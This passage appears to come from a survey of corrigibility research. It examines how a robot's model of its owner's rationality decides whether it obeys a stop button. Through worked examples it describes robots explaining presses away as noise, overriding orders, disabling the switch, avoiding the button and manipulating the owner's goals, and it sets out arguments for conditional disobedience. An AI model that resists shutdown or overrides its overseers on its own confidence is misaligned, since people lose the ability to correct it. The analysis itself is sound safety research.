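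The last two rows of the table assume the robot is right that 95 per cent of the actions it rates this highly are good. If only 60 per cent are, a robot that knows β is exactly 2 will still act without asking, because it believes it is right 95 per cent of the time and she is right only 88 per cent of the time. On average, this leaves her 1.12 worse off than if it had asked. An accurate model of the person therefore does not protect her from a robot that overrates its own judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists human irrationality and agent overconfidence as separate ways the deference result can weaken.

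A robot may also know that it is unsure of β. Because Δ rises linearly with q, only the average of q matters for a single decision. If β is equally likely to be 2 or 12, she is right 73 per cent of the time on average, and a robot with p = 0.7 waits. If the designer programs in only the average noise level, 7, the robot calculates that she is right 64 per cent of the time and goes ahead.

### Explaining a press away

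So far the robot's estimate of its owner's reliability has been fixed. If it also learns how reliable she is, each press of the stop button is evidence about both the plan and the owner. The plan may be bad, or she may be someone who presses stop for no good reason.

Suppose that, before its owner presses stop, the robot is 90 per cent sure that throwing out the box is good. It also thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she is right 95 per cent of the time, and a 30 per cent chance that she is guessing.

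| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a press | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan, reliable owner | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.0315 |
| Good plan, guessing owner | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.1350 |
| Bad plan, reliable owner | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.0665 |
| Bad plan, guessing owner | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.0150 |

The products add up to 0.248. After dividing each product by this total, the robot still assigns a 67 per cent probability to "good", but its belief that she guesses has risen from 30 to 60 per cent. The most likely explanation is now that the plan was fine and she pressed the button at random, so the robot will carry on if it is free to ignore the press.

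A robot that treated her reliability as fixed at the average of 81.5 per cent would also give "good" 67 per cent after one press, since the effect of a single press depends only on that average. The two robots differ if she presses again. If the presses are independent decisions about the same box, the robot that learns her reliability gives "good" 49 per cent after two presses, and the robot with the fixed estimate gives it 32 per cent. Both would now stop, though the learning robot only just. If both had started 91 per cent sure of the plan, the learning robot would still give "good" 52 per cent after two presses and would override her a second time, while the other would stop.

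She can eventually convince this robot by persisting, because someone who guesses is unlikely to press stop many times in a row. Persisting no longer works if the robot thinks an unreliable owner would press stop 95 per cent of the time, whatever the plan is. Its belief that the plan is good then falls to 75 per cent after one press and 73 per cent after two, and stays there however often she presses, because the robot would expect repeated presses from an owner with that habit.

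Explaining a press away also affects the robot's other decisions. In the example with the guessing owner, one press lowers the robot's estimate of how often she is right from 81.5 to 68 per cent. If the robot is 75 per cent sure of its plan for some other box, Δ for that box then falls from 0.26 to −0.29, so it stops asking her about that box. If she had agreed with the first plan instead, the estimate would have risen to 86 per cent.

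This reasoning is correct if the robot's 90 per cent confidence is justified, since a person who keeps rejecting good plans probably is unreliable. But suppose the robot misunderstands what she keeps boxes for, so that all of its plans are bad, and she rightly stops three of them. If the robot treats the plans as unrelated and starts out 90 per cent sure of each one, it ends up 95 per cent sure that she guesses, and her third press lowers its confidence in the third plan only to 87 per cent. It could conclude instead that its way of judging boxes is faulty only if it considered that possible.

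### An owner who might want the opposite

A robot that takes seriously the negated pair, in which the owner has the opposite reward and reliably works against it, will be unsure what her choices show about her reward, even if it can predict them perfectly.

Let U be the value of the action under the plausible pair and π(U) the chance that she allows it. Under the negated pair the value is −U, but the predicted presses are the same. If the robot gives weight w to the negated pair and 1 − w to the plausible one, every expected value is multiplied by (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w. For w up to ½, the incentive is therefore

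Δ_w = (1 − 2w)E[π(U)U] − max((1 − 2w)E[U], 0) = (1 − 2w)Δ.

For the robot with p = 0.6 and an owner with β = 2, the incentive falls from 1.12 to 0.90 at w = 0.1, to 0.22 at w = 0.4 and to zero at w = ½. The robot's expected payoff is then zero whether it acts, waits or switches itself off, because anything that might help the owner is equally likely to harm her by the same amount.

Doubt of this kind weakens the incentive but does not reverse it as long as w stays below ½. The weakened incentive may be too small to outweigh a fixed penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.05, the robot with p = 0.6 stops deferring when w reaches about 0.48. The robot with p = 0.95 and an owner with β = 1 starts with a smaller incentive and stops deferring at about w = 0.3.

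If w is above ½, the robot works against what she appears to want. With w = 0.8, it switches itself off rather than carry out a plan that is 60 per cent likely to be good under the plausible pair. If a plan is only 40 per cent likely to be good under that pair, the robot carries it out without asking, because it thinks she probably wants the plan but would probably stop it.

Observing her behaviour can't change w, because both pairs predict it equally well. A preference for short descriptions doesn't settle w either, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the two pairs are about equally complex. If the two minus signs make the negated pair two bits longer, the usual simplicity prior gives it a quarter of the weight of the plausible pair, so w is 0.2 and the robot keeps 60 per cent of its incentive. If the programming language happens to make the negated pair two bits shorter, w is 0.8.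 The designer therefore has to rule out the negated pair by assumption.

### A robot that hears the order first

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits has to accept the person's decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a robot that can disobey. At each step, the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to follow the order or take a different action. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation and the action, such as how far a box moves or how heavy it is. The human knows the weights, θ, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. The paper calls the general model a supervision POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for acting when part of the situation is hidden. Most of its results concern a simpler version in which the robot's actions don't affect which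 situation comes next.

Obedience here is the probability that the robot does what the human ordered. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the human gets, on average, from the robot's choice compared with following the order. A blindly obedient robot has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

Given correct models, the best possible robot averages θ over all the values it still considers possible (the posterior mean) and takes the action that is best for that average. The robot's autonomy advantage is never negative, because it can always follow the order and departs from it only when it expects to do better.

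Milli and colleagues prove that this optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she never errs, the robot can discard every θ under which any of her orders was not the best action. Her latest order is then the best action under every θ that remains, so it is also best on average. If she does err, a robot with the right model eventually learns θ and recognises some of her orders as mistakes. In the long run it follows an order only when that order is the best action, and so avoids all the loss her mistakes would have caused.

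The less rational the human is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence. In simulations with ten actions, ten features and a noise level of 2, obedience falls over time as the autonomy advantage rises. Under the model's assumptions, the human is better off each time the robot becomes more willing to overrule her.

Those assumptions include that the human is noisily rational and that the robot knows in what way. The long-run result requires the robot's estimate of θ to converge to the true value, which isn't guaranteed if the robot doesn't know her planner either. For example, a robot that gives the negated pair weight w has a posterior mean of (1 − 2w)θ. If w is below ½, this mean favours the same actions as θ and the robot behaves perfectly, but it favours the worst actions as soon as w exceeds ½.

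### A wrong noise level

Milli and colleagues also consider a robot that has the right kind of model but the wrong β. If the robot uses maximum-likelihood estimation, it picks the θ that makes her orders most probable, without using prior beliefs. Its actions are then the same whatever β it assumes, but the optimal robot's actions can change.

This follows from the rescaling described earlier, because noisily rational choices depend only on θ/β. The orders determine the best-fitting ratio, and the robot multiplies it by the β it assumes. If that β is three times too large, its estimate of θ is also three times too large, but the same action still scores highest. A prior, however, is a belief about θ itself, so its scale doesn't depend on β. Assuming a different β therefore changes the strength of the evidence relative to the prior.

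For example, suppose the owner has ordered the robot to keep seven of ten similar boxes and throw out three. Let θ be how much better it is for her to keep a box than to throw it out. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ/β is log(7/3) ≈ 0.85, so a robot that assumes β = 1 estimates θ at 0.85, and one that assumes β = 4 estimates it at 3.4. Both would keep the next box.

Suppose the robot's prior makes it 80 per cent sure that keeping such a box is one point worse for her and 20 per cent sure that it is one point better. Each order shifts the log odds by 1/β, and she has given four more orders to keep than to throw out, so the total shift is 4/β. With β = 1, the robot becomes 93 per cent sure that keeping is better. With β = 4, it becomes only 40 per cent sure and would throw out the next box even if she ordered it to keep it. Overestimating her noise therefore makes the robot rely more on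 its prior.

Maximum-likelihood estimation also makes a robot more obedient at the start. After one order, the robot chooses the weights that make that order most probable, and under those weights the order is the best action. It therefore follows the first order whenever any weights could make it the best action. The designer has to limit the size of the weights, because larger ones would always fit better. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot acting on an estimate of θ would follow the first order, this one does too. A robot that uses the posterior mean may start with a prior strong enough to make it overrule the human's first order.

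They conclude that the "optimal" method may be the wrong one to build, since its optimality depends on a β that nobody knows exactly. But the argument covers only a single noise level for all her orders, not a mixture of sources of different quality, and rescaling doesn't correct a bias such as a habit of saying "keep it".

A robot that follows orders would not necessarily choose to wait for one. The maximum-likelihood robot is obedient in Milli and colleagues' model because the human always gives an order before the robot acts. But it works with a single estimate, like the robot that never deferred in Benavoli and colleagues' simulations.

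### Missing and extra features

A robot may also have an incomplete list of the things a person could care about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a maximum-likelihood robot that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than one with the right model. Its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning its owner would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the right model, still did better than a blindly obedient robot, and eventually reached the largest possible advantage.

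The fewer features a robot has, the more often no reward it can represent would make an order the best one, and the robot then treats the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions that score −1, 0 and 1 on each of two features. No weights on these features make the middle action the single best choice, so the robot will never follow an order to take it. Similarly, if a robot scores only how far it moves a box, its reward can favor leaving the box where it is or moving it as far away as possible. If its owner tells it to leave the box halfway, where she can reach it, no reward the robot can represent explains the order.

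"Should Robots Be Obedient?" recommends giving a robot's reward model too many features rather than too few. If the model has too few, the owner can't correct the robot simply by giving more orders, because the robot misreads her orders. The paper also proposes a test that a robot can use to detect that its model is missing features.

### Corrections that look like noise

Experiments with people and a robot arm show how a missing feature can make a sensible person look irrational. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes the arm away because it is carrying a cup too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance from people. Her push also happens to move the arm nearer the table, so an ordinary learning method infers that she wants the cup carried lower.

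Their method first asks how rational the push would be if it were about something the robot knows. It compares the push u with the weakest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount. In the notation used here, the estimated noise level is

β = 2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)/k,

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. Suppose there are two, and she pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways. If she had only wanted the cup lower, pushing straight down with a force of 3 would have been enough, so β is 2(25 − 9)/2 = 16. If she pushes with 3 downwards and 0.5 sideways, β is 0.25, and it is reasonable to conclude that she meant "lower". The robot uses this estimate to judge how likely it is that the push concerned a feature it knows, and it learns correspondingly more or less. If it is sure that the push was about something else, it learns nothing.

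Twelve people then corrected the arm on four tasks, with this method and with one that learned from every push. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, the new method brought its movements significantly closer to the ones they were trying to teach. When the robot did have the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but no significant difference in how well the robot understood what they wanted or completed the task. Ignoring a correction prevents unintended learning but doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

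In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had the robot infer the weights and the noise level together from demonstrations. They fixed the overall size of the weights to remove the ambiguity of scale. They interpret a high noise level as a sign that the robot doesn't understand the person, and suggest several responses. For example, a robot working on a shared task might stop and ask the person what she meant, while one carrying out a task close to her might dismiss the correction and continue as planned.

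A person most needs an off-switch when the robot has overlooked something she cares about, which is also when her press looks most like noise to the robot. If the robot stops when it can't explain a press, she stays in control, but if it dismisses such presses, she loses control in the cases the switch is meant for. Bobu and colleagues don't discuss off-switches, and dismissing a nudge to a cup does little harm, but the same calculation could justify either response to a press.

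The estimated noise can also be too high or too low. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the distance to the table over the whole movement, which made it best to lower the cup to table height immediately, so the robot treated the gradual movement as error. It could not tell from one demonstration what people wanted, though all twelve together were enough. In another task, people tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some also happened to keep it away from a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they were protecting the laptop.

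They expect such confusion to become more common as the robot can represent more rewards, because some reward will then come close to explaining almost any single correction. This complicates the advice to give robots more features, since adding features makes a robot more likely to obey but also makes it harder for the robot to detect that some are still missing.

### Whose estimate justifies disobedience

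One can read Milli and colleagues' theorem as a defence of disobedience. They say that a self-driving car going too fast in the snow should let its owner take over, but that a car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. If a robot's model is right, it disobeys an order only when it expects the person to be better off as a result, so forcing it to obey would make her bear the consequences of her own mistakes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly defines good shutdown behaviour relative to the circumstances and doesn't require an agent to comply with every request to shut down.

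The theorem can also be read as a warning, because the robot decides whether to disobey using its own estimate of the owner's rationality. Suppose the owner has stopped the robot from throwing out each of ten boxes. She may be careful and value them all, in which case throwing out the next one is worth −4 to her, or she may press stop by habit, in which case it is worth 4. Let v be the probability the robot assigns to her being careful. She would press stop every time in either case, so the presses leave v unchanged. When she presses stop again, ignoring her has an expected value of 4(1 − 2v) and obeying is worth 0, so the robot obeys if v is above ½ and ignores her if it is below. Whoever chose the starting value of v has therefore decided whether she can stop the robot, and she cannot change that with the button.

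A robot that thinks its owner is not very rational may also prefer to get its information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about the reward. If there are other sources, the robot may have a reason to disable its switch, consult them and then decide. Suppose the robot with p = 0.6 could read her letters, which would tell it the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Reading them would be worth 4(0.8 − 0.6) = 0.8. Suppose also that it can't both read the letters and ask her. If it correctly believes that her β is 2, it asks her, which is worth 1.12. If it wrongly believes that her β is 12, it disables the switch and reads the letters.

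Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot trying to serve an irrational person as well as possible would take control away from her, which they call the darker side of the theorem. In their model, the robot can leave her alone or change her behavior by means ranging from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. It would score higher by making her pursue her own goals flawlessly than by leaving her as she is. This would preserve her goals, but the model has no notion of self-determination, so it doesn't penalize the robot for changing her.

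The robot might do better still by giving her new goals. Armstrong and Mindermann let it assign a small probability ε to the new goals then being her true ones. Suppose her present goals could bring her at most 10 points, of which she gets 7 by herself. The robot could instead make her want something easy that is worth 100 points, while she still gets 6 points by her old goals. With ε = 0.05, the expected score is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7, more than the 10 points she would get by pursuing her present goals perfectly. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, since a large enough reward outweighs a small probability.

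Milli and colleagues expect any real robot's model of people to be wrong in some way, and warn that the autonomy advantage can turn into what they call "rebellion regret". They advise aiming eventually for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but making sure in the meantime that robots err on the side of obedience. How much the owner loses under that policy depends on how good the robot's judgement is. In the first example, the owner lost 0.07 per decision from the robot obeying too readily when it was right 60 per cent of the time, and 1.47 when it was right 95 per cent of the time. A designer therefore needs evidence of the robot's accuracy other than the robot's own confidence.

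## Designs that make obedience depend less on the rationality estimate

A trial period can provide some of that evidence. Milli and colleagues propose "policy mixing", in which the robot obeys every order at first and uses those orders to check its model before acting on its own judgement. Other designs keep the shutdown decision out of the robot's calculations, or have the robot look for actions that would be acceptable for several kinds of person.

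### A trial period of obedience

In the version that Milli and colleagues tested, the robot first obeys a fixed number of orders as a trial. For each order, it estimates the reward weights θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. A maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always choose the same action, because it readily follows first orders. If it does so too rarely, it concludes that its model is missing features and obeys from then on. In simulations with a ten-order trial, this robot served people better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

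The check detects orders that no reward can explain, but a robot with the wrong planner may be able to explain every order. The earlier owner ordered the robot to keep seven of ten similar boxes. If she has no habits and a noise level of 1, the correct estimate is that keeping such a box is better by 0.85. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that she has a habit of saying "keep" that works like a bonus of 2. All ten orders pass the check, because a strong enough wish to keep or throw out a box can explain any single order. But from the ten orders together, the robot infers that keeping a box is better by 0.85 − 2 = −1.15. After the trial, it throws out the next box even if she orders the robot to keep it. Further orders won't reveal the mistake, because the robot's model correctly predicts that she will say "keep" 70 per cent of the time.

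The check catches the negated pair. A robot that thinks its owner works against her own wishes would always choose something other than what she ordered, so it would fail the check and stay obedient, though it would pass a check that scored only its predictions.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is cooperative IRL), Carey (2017) describes another error that testing the robot's predictions would not catch. A robot's software treats two actions as one and always performs the worse of them. The robot sees the person choose this merged action every time, so it predicts her perfectly and passes the trial, but then it performs the worse action indefinitely. If the better action was shutting down, she can no longer stop the robot with an order.

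### A shutdown rule outside the robot's reasoning

Carey compares a robot that decides for itself whether to shut down with one that a designer has hard-coded to shut down. In his game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ, and the robot tries to infer it from her orders.

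There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This gives 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no order can change the faulty robot's choice. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the outcome is −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average, and no outcome is better than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does.

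An off-switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond to it, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the designer hard-codes the response, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot starts to take the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one is stopped at 0, so with a 90% chance that the robot works, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

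The rule can be useful even if she sometimes fails to stop a faulty robot. When she fails, she loses 24 on average from the risky action. If she fails in a fraction f of the faulty cases, the expected value is 0.9 − 2.4f, which is positive when f is less than 3/8.

Carey's robot is wrong about the reward function, not about the human's rationality. But the theorem that a robot's disobedience can only help requires correct beliefs about θ, and a wrong planner can distort those beliefs as badly as a wrong sign. The hard-coded rule protects against both errors because it uses neither the reward nor the planner. The exact numbers don't carry over, since they depend on the probability and severity Carey chose for the fault. Carey also assumes that the human knows when to press the button. If an owner pressed stop out of habit, the rule would block good plans too.

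The rule applies only in states where the button works. When Carey gives the faulty robot a route that avoids those states, the robot takes it, and the expected value is negative again. The robot avoids the button because it predicts that the human, who sometimes makes mistakes, might press it.

The rationality estimate matters again here, because a robot that has to obey the switch has more reason to avoid it if it thinks its owner is irrational. Suppose a robot is sure that throwing out a box is worth 4 to its owner. If it believes her noise level is 2, it expects her to stop it wrongly 12 per cent of the time, so it would give up as much as 0.48 to avoid the switch. If it believes her noise level is 12, it would give up as much as 1.67.

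Carey tries two ways to remove this incentive. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes every robot shut down, including the working ones, so the game is worth nothing. The second, Armstrong's utility indifference, compensates the robot for the reward it would have earned by continuing. If the designer calculates the compensation from the point where the robot reaches the button, the robot will go around the button for even a tiny benefit. If the compensation also covers what the robot could earn by avoiding the button, the robot is exactly indifferent and its choice is undefined. Letting the human break every tie would restore her control, but the robot would then have no autonomy wherever shutdown was possible.

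Carey recommends giving a robot a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify. The robot would have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't construct one.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Designers can also make obedience part of what the robot values. In one version that Benavoli and colleagues consider, the robot gets a bonus for following the human's current instruction, whether to shut down or stay on. If the bonus is larger than anything at stake in the task, the robot has no reason to prevent a shutdown or cause one. But the stakes add up over time, so a bonus of 10 outweighs one task worth 4 but not three of them. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans infinitely good, so the robot couldn't choose between them.

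Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic ranking, which compares plans on obedience first and on the task only to break ties. They assume that the human's errors affect only her preferences about the task, because an instruction to shut down is simple enough for her to get right. An owner who presses stop out of habit violates this assumption. The robot would still obey her, and she would bear the loss. Shutting down must also leave things in a safe state, as when an aeroplane's autopilot hands over to a pilot.

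In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes five objectives with weights far enough apart that the earlier objectives outweigh the later ones. The weights in this table are invented, but they meet his conditions for a task worth between −4 and 4 if every step with side effects incurs the full caution penalty of 1.

| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 19 |
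| Access to the switch | A penalty for changing the chance that the switch works | 15 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 10 |
| Caution | A penalty for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals | 9 |
| Task | The value of the outcome to the human | 1 |

Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game with partial information, the best policy always waits if it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects. It pursues the task only within those limits. The first step of the proof replaces every unapproved action with waiting. Writing α₁ to α₅ for the weights and B for the most the task can be worth, this improves the robot's total score by at least

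2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 38 − 20 − 9 − 8 = 1

for each such action. The probability that the human decides correctly doesn't appear in this formula. The robot therefore waits however irrational it thinks she is, and however the information is divided between them.

The robot's model of its owner still affects what it tells her. Among true messages with few side effects, it chooses the one it expects to lead to the best outcome, given how it thinks she will respond. A robot that underrates her might mention the clutter but not the papers. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information.

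An obedient robot isn't necessarily beneficial. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so the robot obeys and she ends up with −2. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that she stops the robot whenever the action looks worse to her than shutting down, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average. How well she does still depends on her real competence, even though the robot's estimate of it no longer affects whether it obeys.

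If the robot learns the objectives only approximately, the guarantee becomes an upper limit on the probability of failure. With the example weights and perfect planning, that probability stays below about 9 per cent for a single round if the error in the learned total score is at most 0.01.

Over many rounds, the conditions are much stricter. The proof has to account for everything the robot could gain later by disobeying now, and it holds only if the discount factor is below ½. A reward ten steps away would then count for less than a thousandth of its value. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards for more patient robots. Limiting only the task reward wouldn't be enough, because the later gains can also come from the other four objectives.

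Ranking obedience strictly above task reward prevents the robot from trading obedience for reward. But if the robot adds up its obedience over time, it might still disobey once now so that it can obey more often later.

### Treating an action as a signal

A person might also correct a robot through ordinary actions, if the robot interprets them as deliberate signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will add one more, and then the robot will add another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot is initially 80 per cent sure that she wants B.

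A robot that interprets the person's actions as if she were working alone expects her to place her block at the side every time if she wants A, and half the time if she wants B. When she places it at the side, the robot's belief in A rises only from 20 to 33 per cent, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also completes B. She can't get A with either move, even though the robot assumes that she is perfectly rational.

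The proposed robot assumes that the person chooses her action partly to inform it. If she wanted B, she could put her block on top, which would leave no doubt and make the result no worse for her. If she puts it at the side, the robot therefore concludes that she wants A, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works when each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the value of the result.

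The proof applies to the limit of a perfectly rational person. In the example, with a human noise level of 0.2, the robot is 71 per cent sure of A after the person places a block at the side. With a noise level of 1, it is only 31 per cent sure and builds B again. Both figures come from the paper's formulas, with its standard setting for the robot's noise.

The method also has a drawback if she isn't trying to signal. Someone who wants B and acts as if she were alone will place her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. If each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one −1, and four in five people want B, people who act as if they were alone average 1.2 with this robot and 1.6 with the one that ignores signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. In this example, someone who knows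 the convention can get either shape, but someone who doesn't is worse off on average.

### Choosing for several kinds of person

A designer who doesn't know which planner is right might look for an action that is acceptable under all the plausible ones. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose something close to this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They take every reward compatible with the data and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. One of their models of the person assumes only that her behaviour falls short of the best she could do by at most t. This covers all planners within that limit, whether their mistakes come from noise, habit or short-sightedness.

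Suppose keeping a box could be anywhere from 4 points better to 4 points worse for its owner than throwing it out, and her mistakes lose her at most 1 point. If she presses stop to keep the robot from throwing the box out, the robot can infer that keeping it is at most 1 point worse. Obeying her could lose her up to 1 point and ignoring her could lose her up to 4, so the robot obeys without estimating how often she makes mistakes.

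This changes if the robot can choose at random, as the paper allows. It then minimizes its worst expected loss, at 0.8, by keeping the box with probability 0.8 and throwing it out otherwise. A designer who wants obedience has to rule out such random choices.

The designer also has to choose t. If the owner's mistakes can cause a loss of 4, her press rules out nothing, and the robot can do no better than toss a coin, with an expected loss of 2. That is half the worst possible loss, which is also the limit Armstrong and Mindermann give for a robot that considers every planner. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no robust solution, and propose calculating the worst-case loss to see whether the robot needs more data.

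The robot could also ask for help. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024), the robot lists the person's plausible intentions and asks her only if they call for different actions. It doesn't need to ask whether she is sorting "vegetables" or "produce" if both go in the same bin. A designer could apply the same rule to planners, so that the robot acts without asking when all of them recommend the same action. But the method assumes that her answer reveals her true intention, and a robot that is unsure of her planner can't assume that.

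The direction of an error can also matter. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) considers robots that misjudge which actions a person can take. If an owner leaves a heavy box in the hallway because she can't lift it, a robot that overestimates her strength may conclude that she likes it there, and in the worst case it learns the wrong reward. A robot that underestimates what she can do keeps several explanations open, so at worst it learns nothing.

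Designers can also test an assistant with people unlike those it trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues trained Minecraft assistants with each of eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with models that combined planning and imitation did best, and those trained with near-rational models did worst. This suggests training with the combined models, but all the people were simulated, so it doesn't guarantee good results with a real person.

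Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting people say that they can't compare two options, so that they aren't forced into inconsistent choices that look like mistakes. The robot then prefers one option to another only if the first is better by all of the person's standards. If the person makes no errors, deferring to her is never worse by this test. But the robot will often be unable to rank its options.

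### The case against unconditional obedience

Defenders of value learning object that a robot that always obeys can't use what it has learned to prevent a person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues measure the gain from preventing them as the autonomy advantage. When the robot's judgement is much better than the person's, a rule that always made it wait would give up that gain at every decision.

A robot that obeys unconditionally also does so regardless of who gives the order and why. The order may come from a child, as in the car example, or from a burglar who switches the robot off to stop it from raising the alarm. A robot that reasons about its owner's interests might recognise that neither order serves them.

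This objection applies more strongly to a robot that obeys every order than to one that must obey only a shutdown. A burglar could order the first robot to carry valuables out of the house, but could only stop the second. Stopping can still do harm, for example if the robot is driving a car or looking after a patient. Designers can reduce the risk by restricting who can reach the switch and making the robot stop safely. Restricting access means that the designers judge in advance who is competent to use the switch, instead of leaving that judgement to the robot.

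Carey replies that a shutdown button is a last resort for when other safeguards have failed. A robot that accepted correction only because of value learning would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and he considers the necessary calculations intractable. Its designers would have to use approximations, and an error in those could remove the robot's reason to obey just when people needed to stop it.
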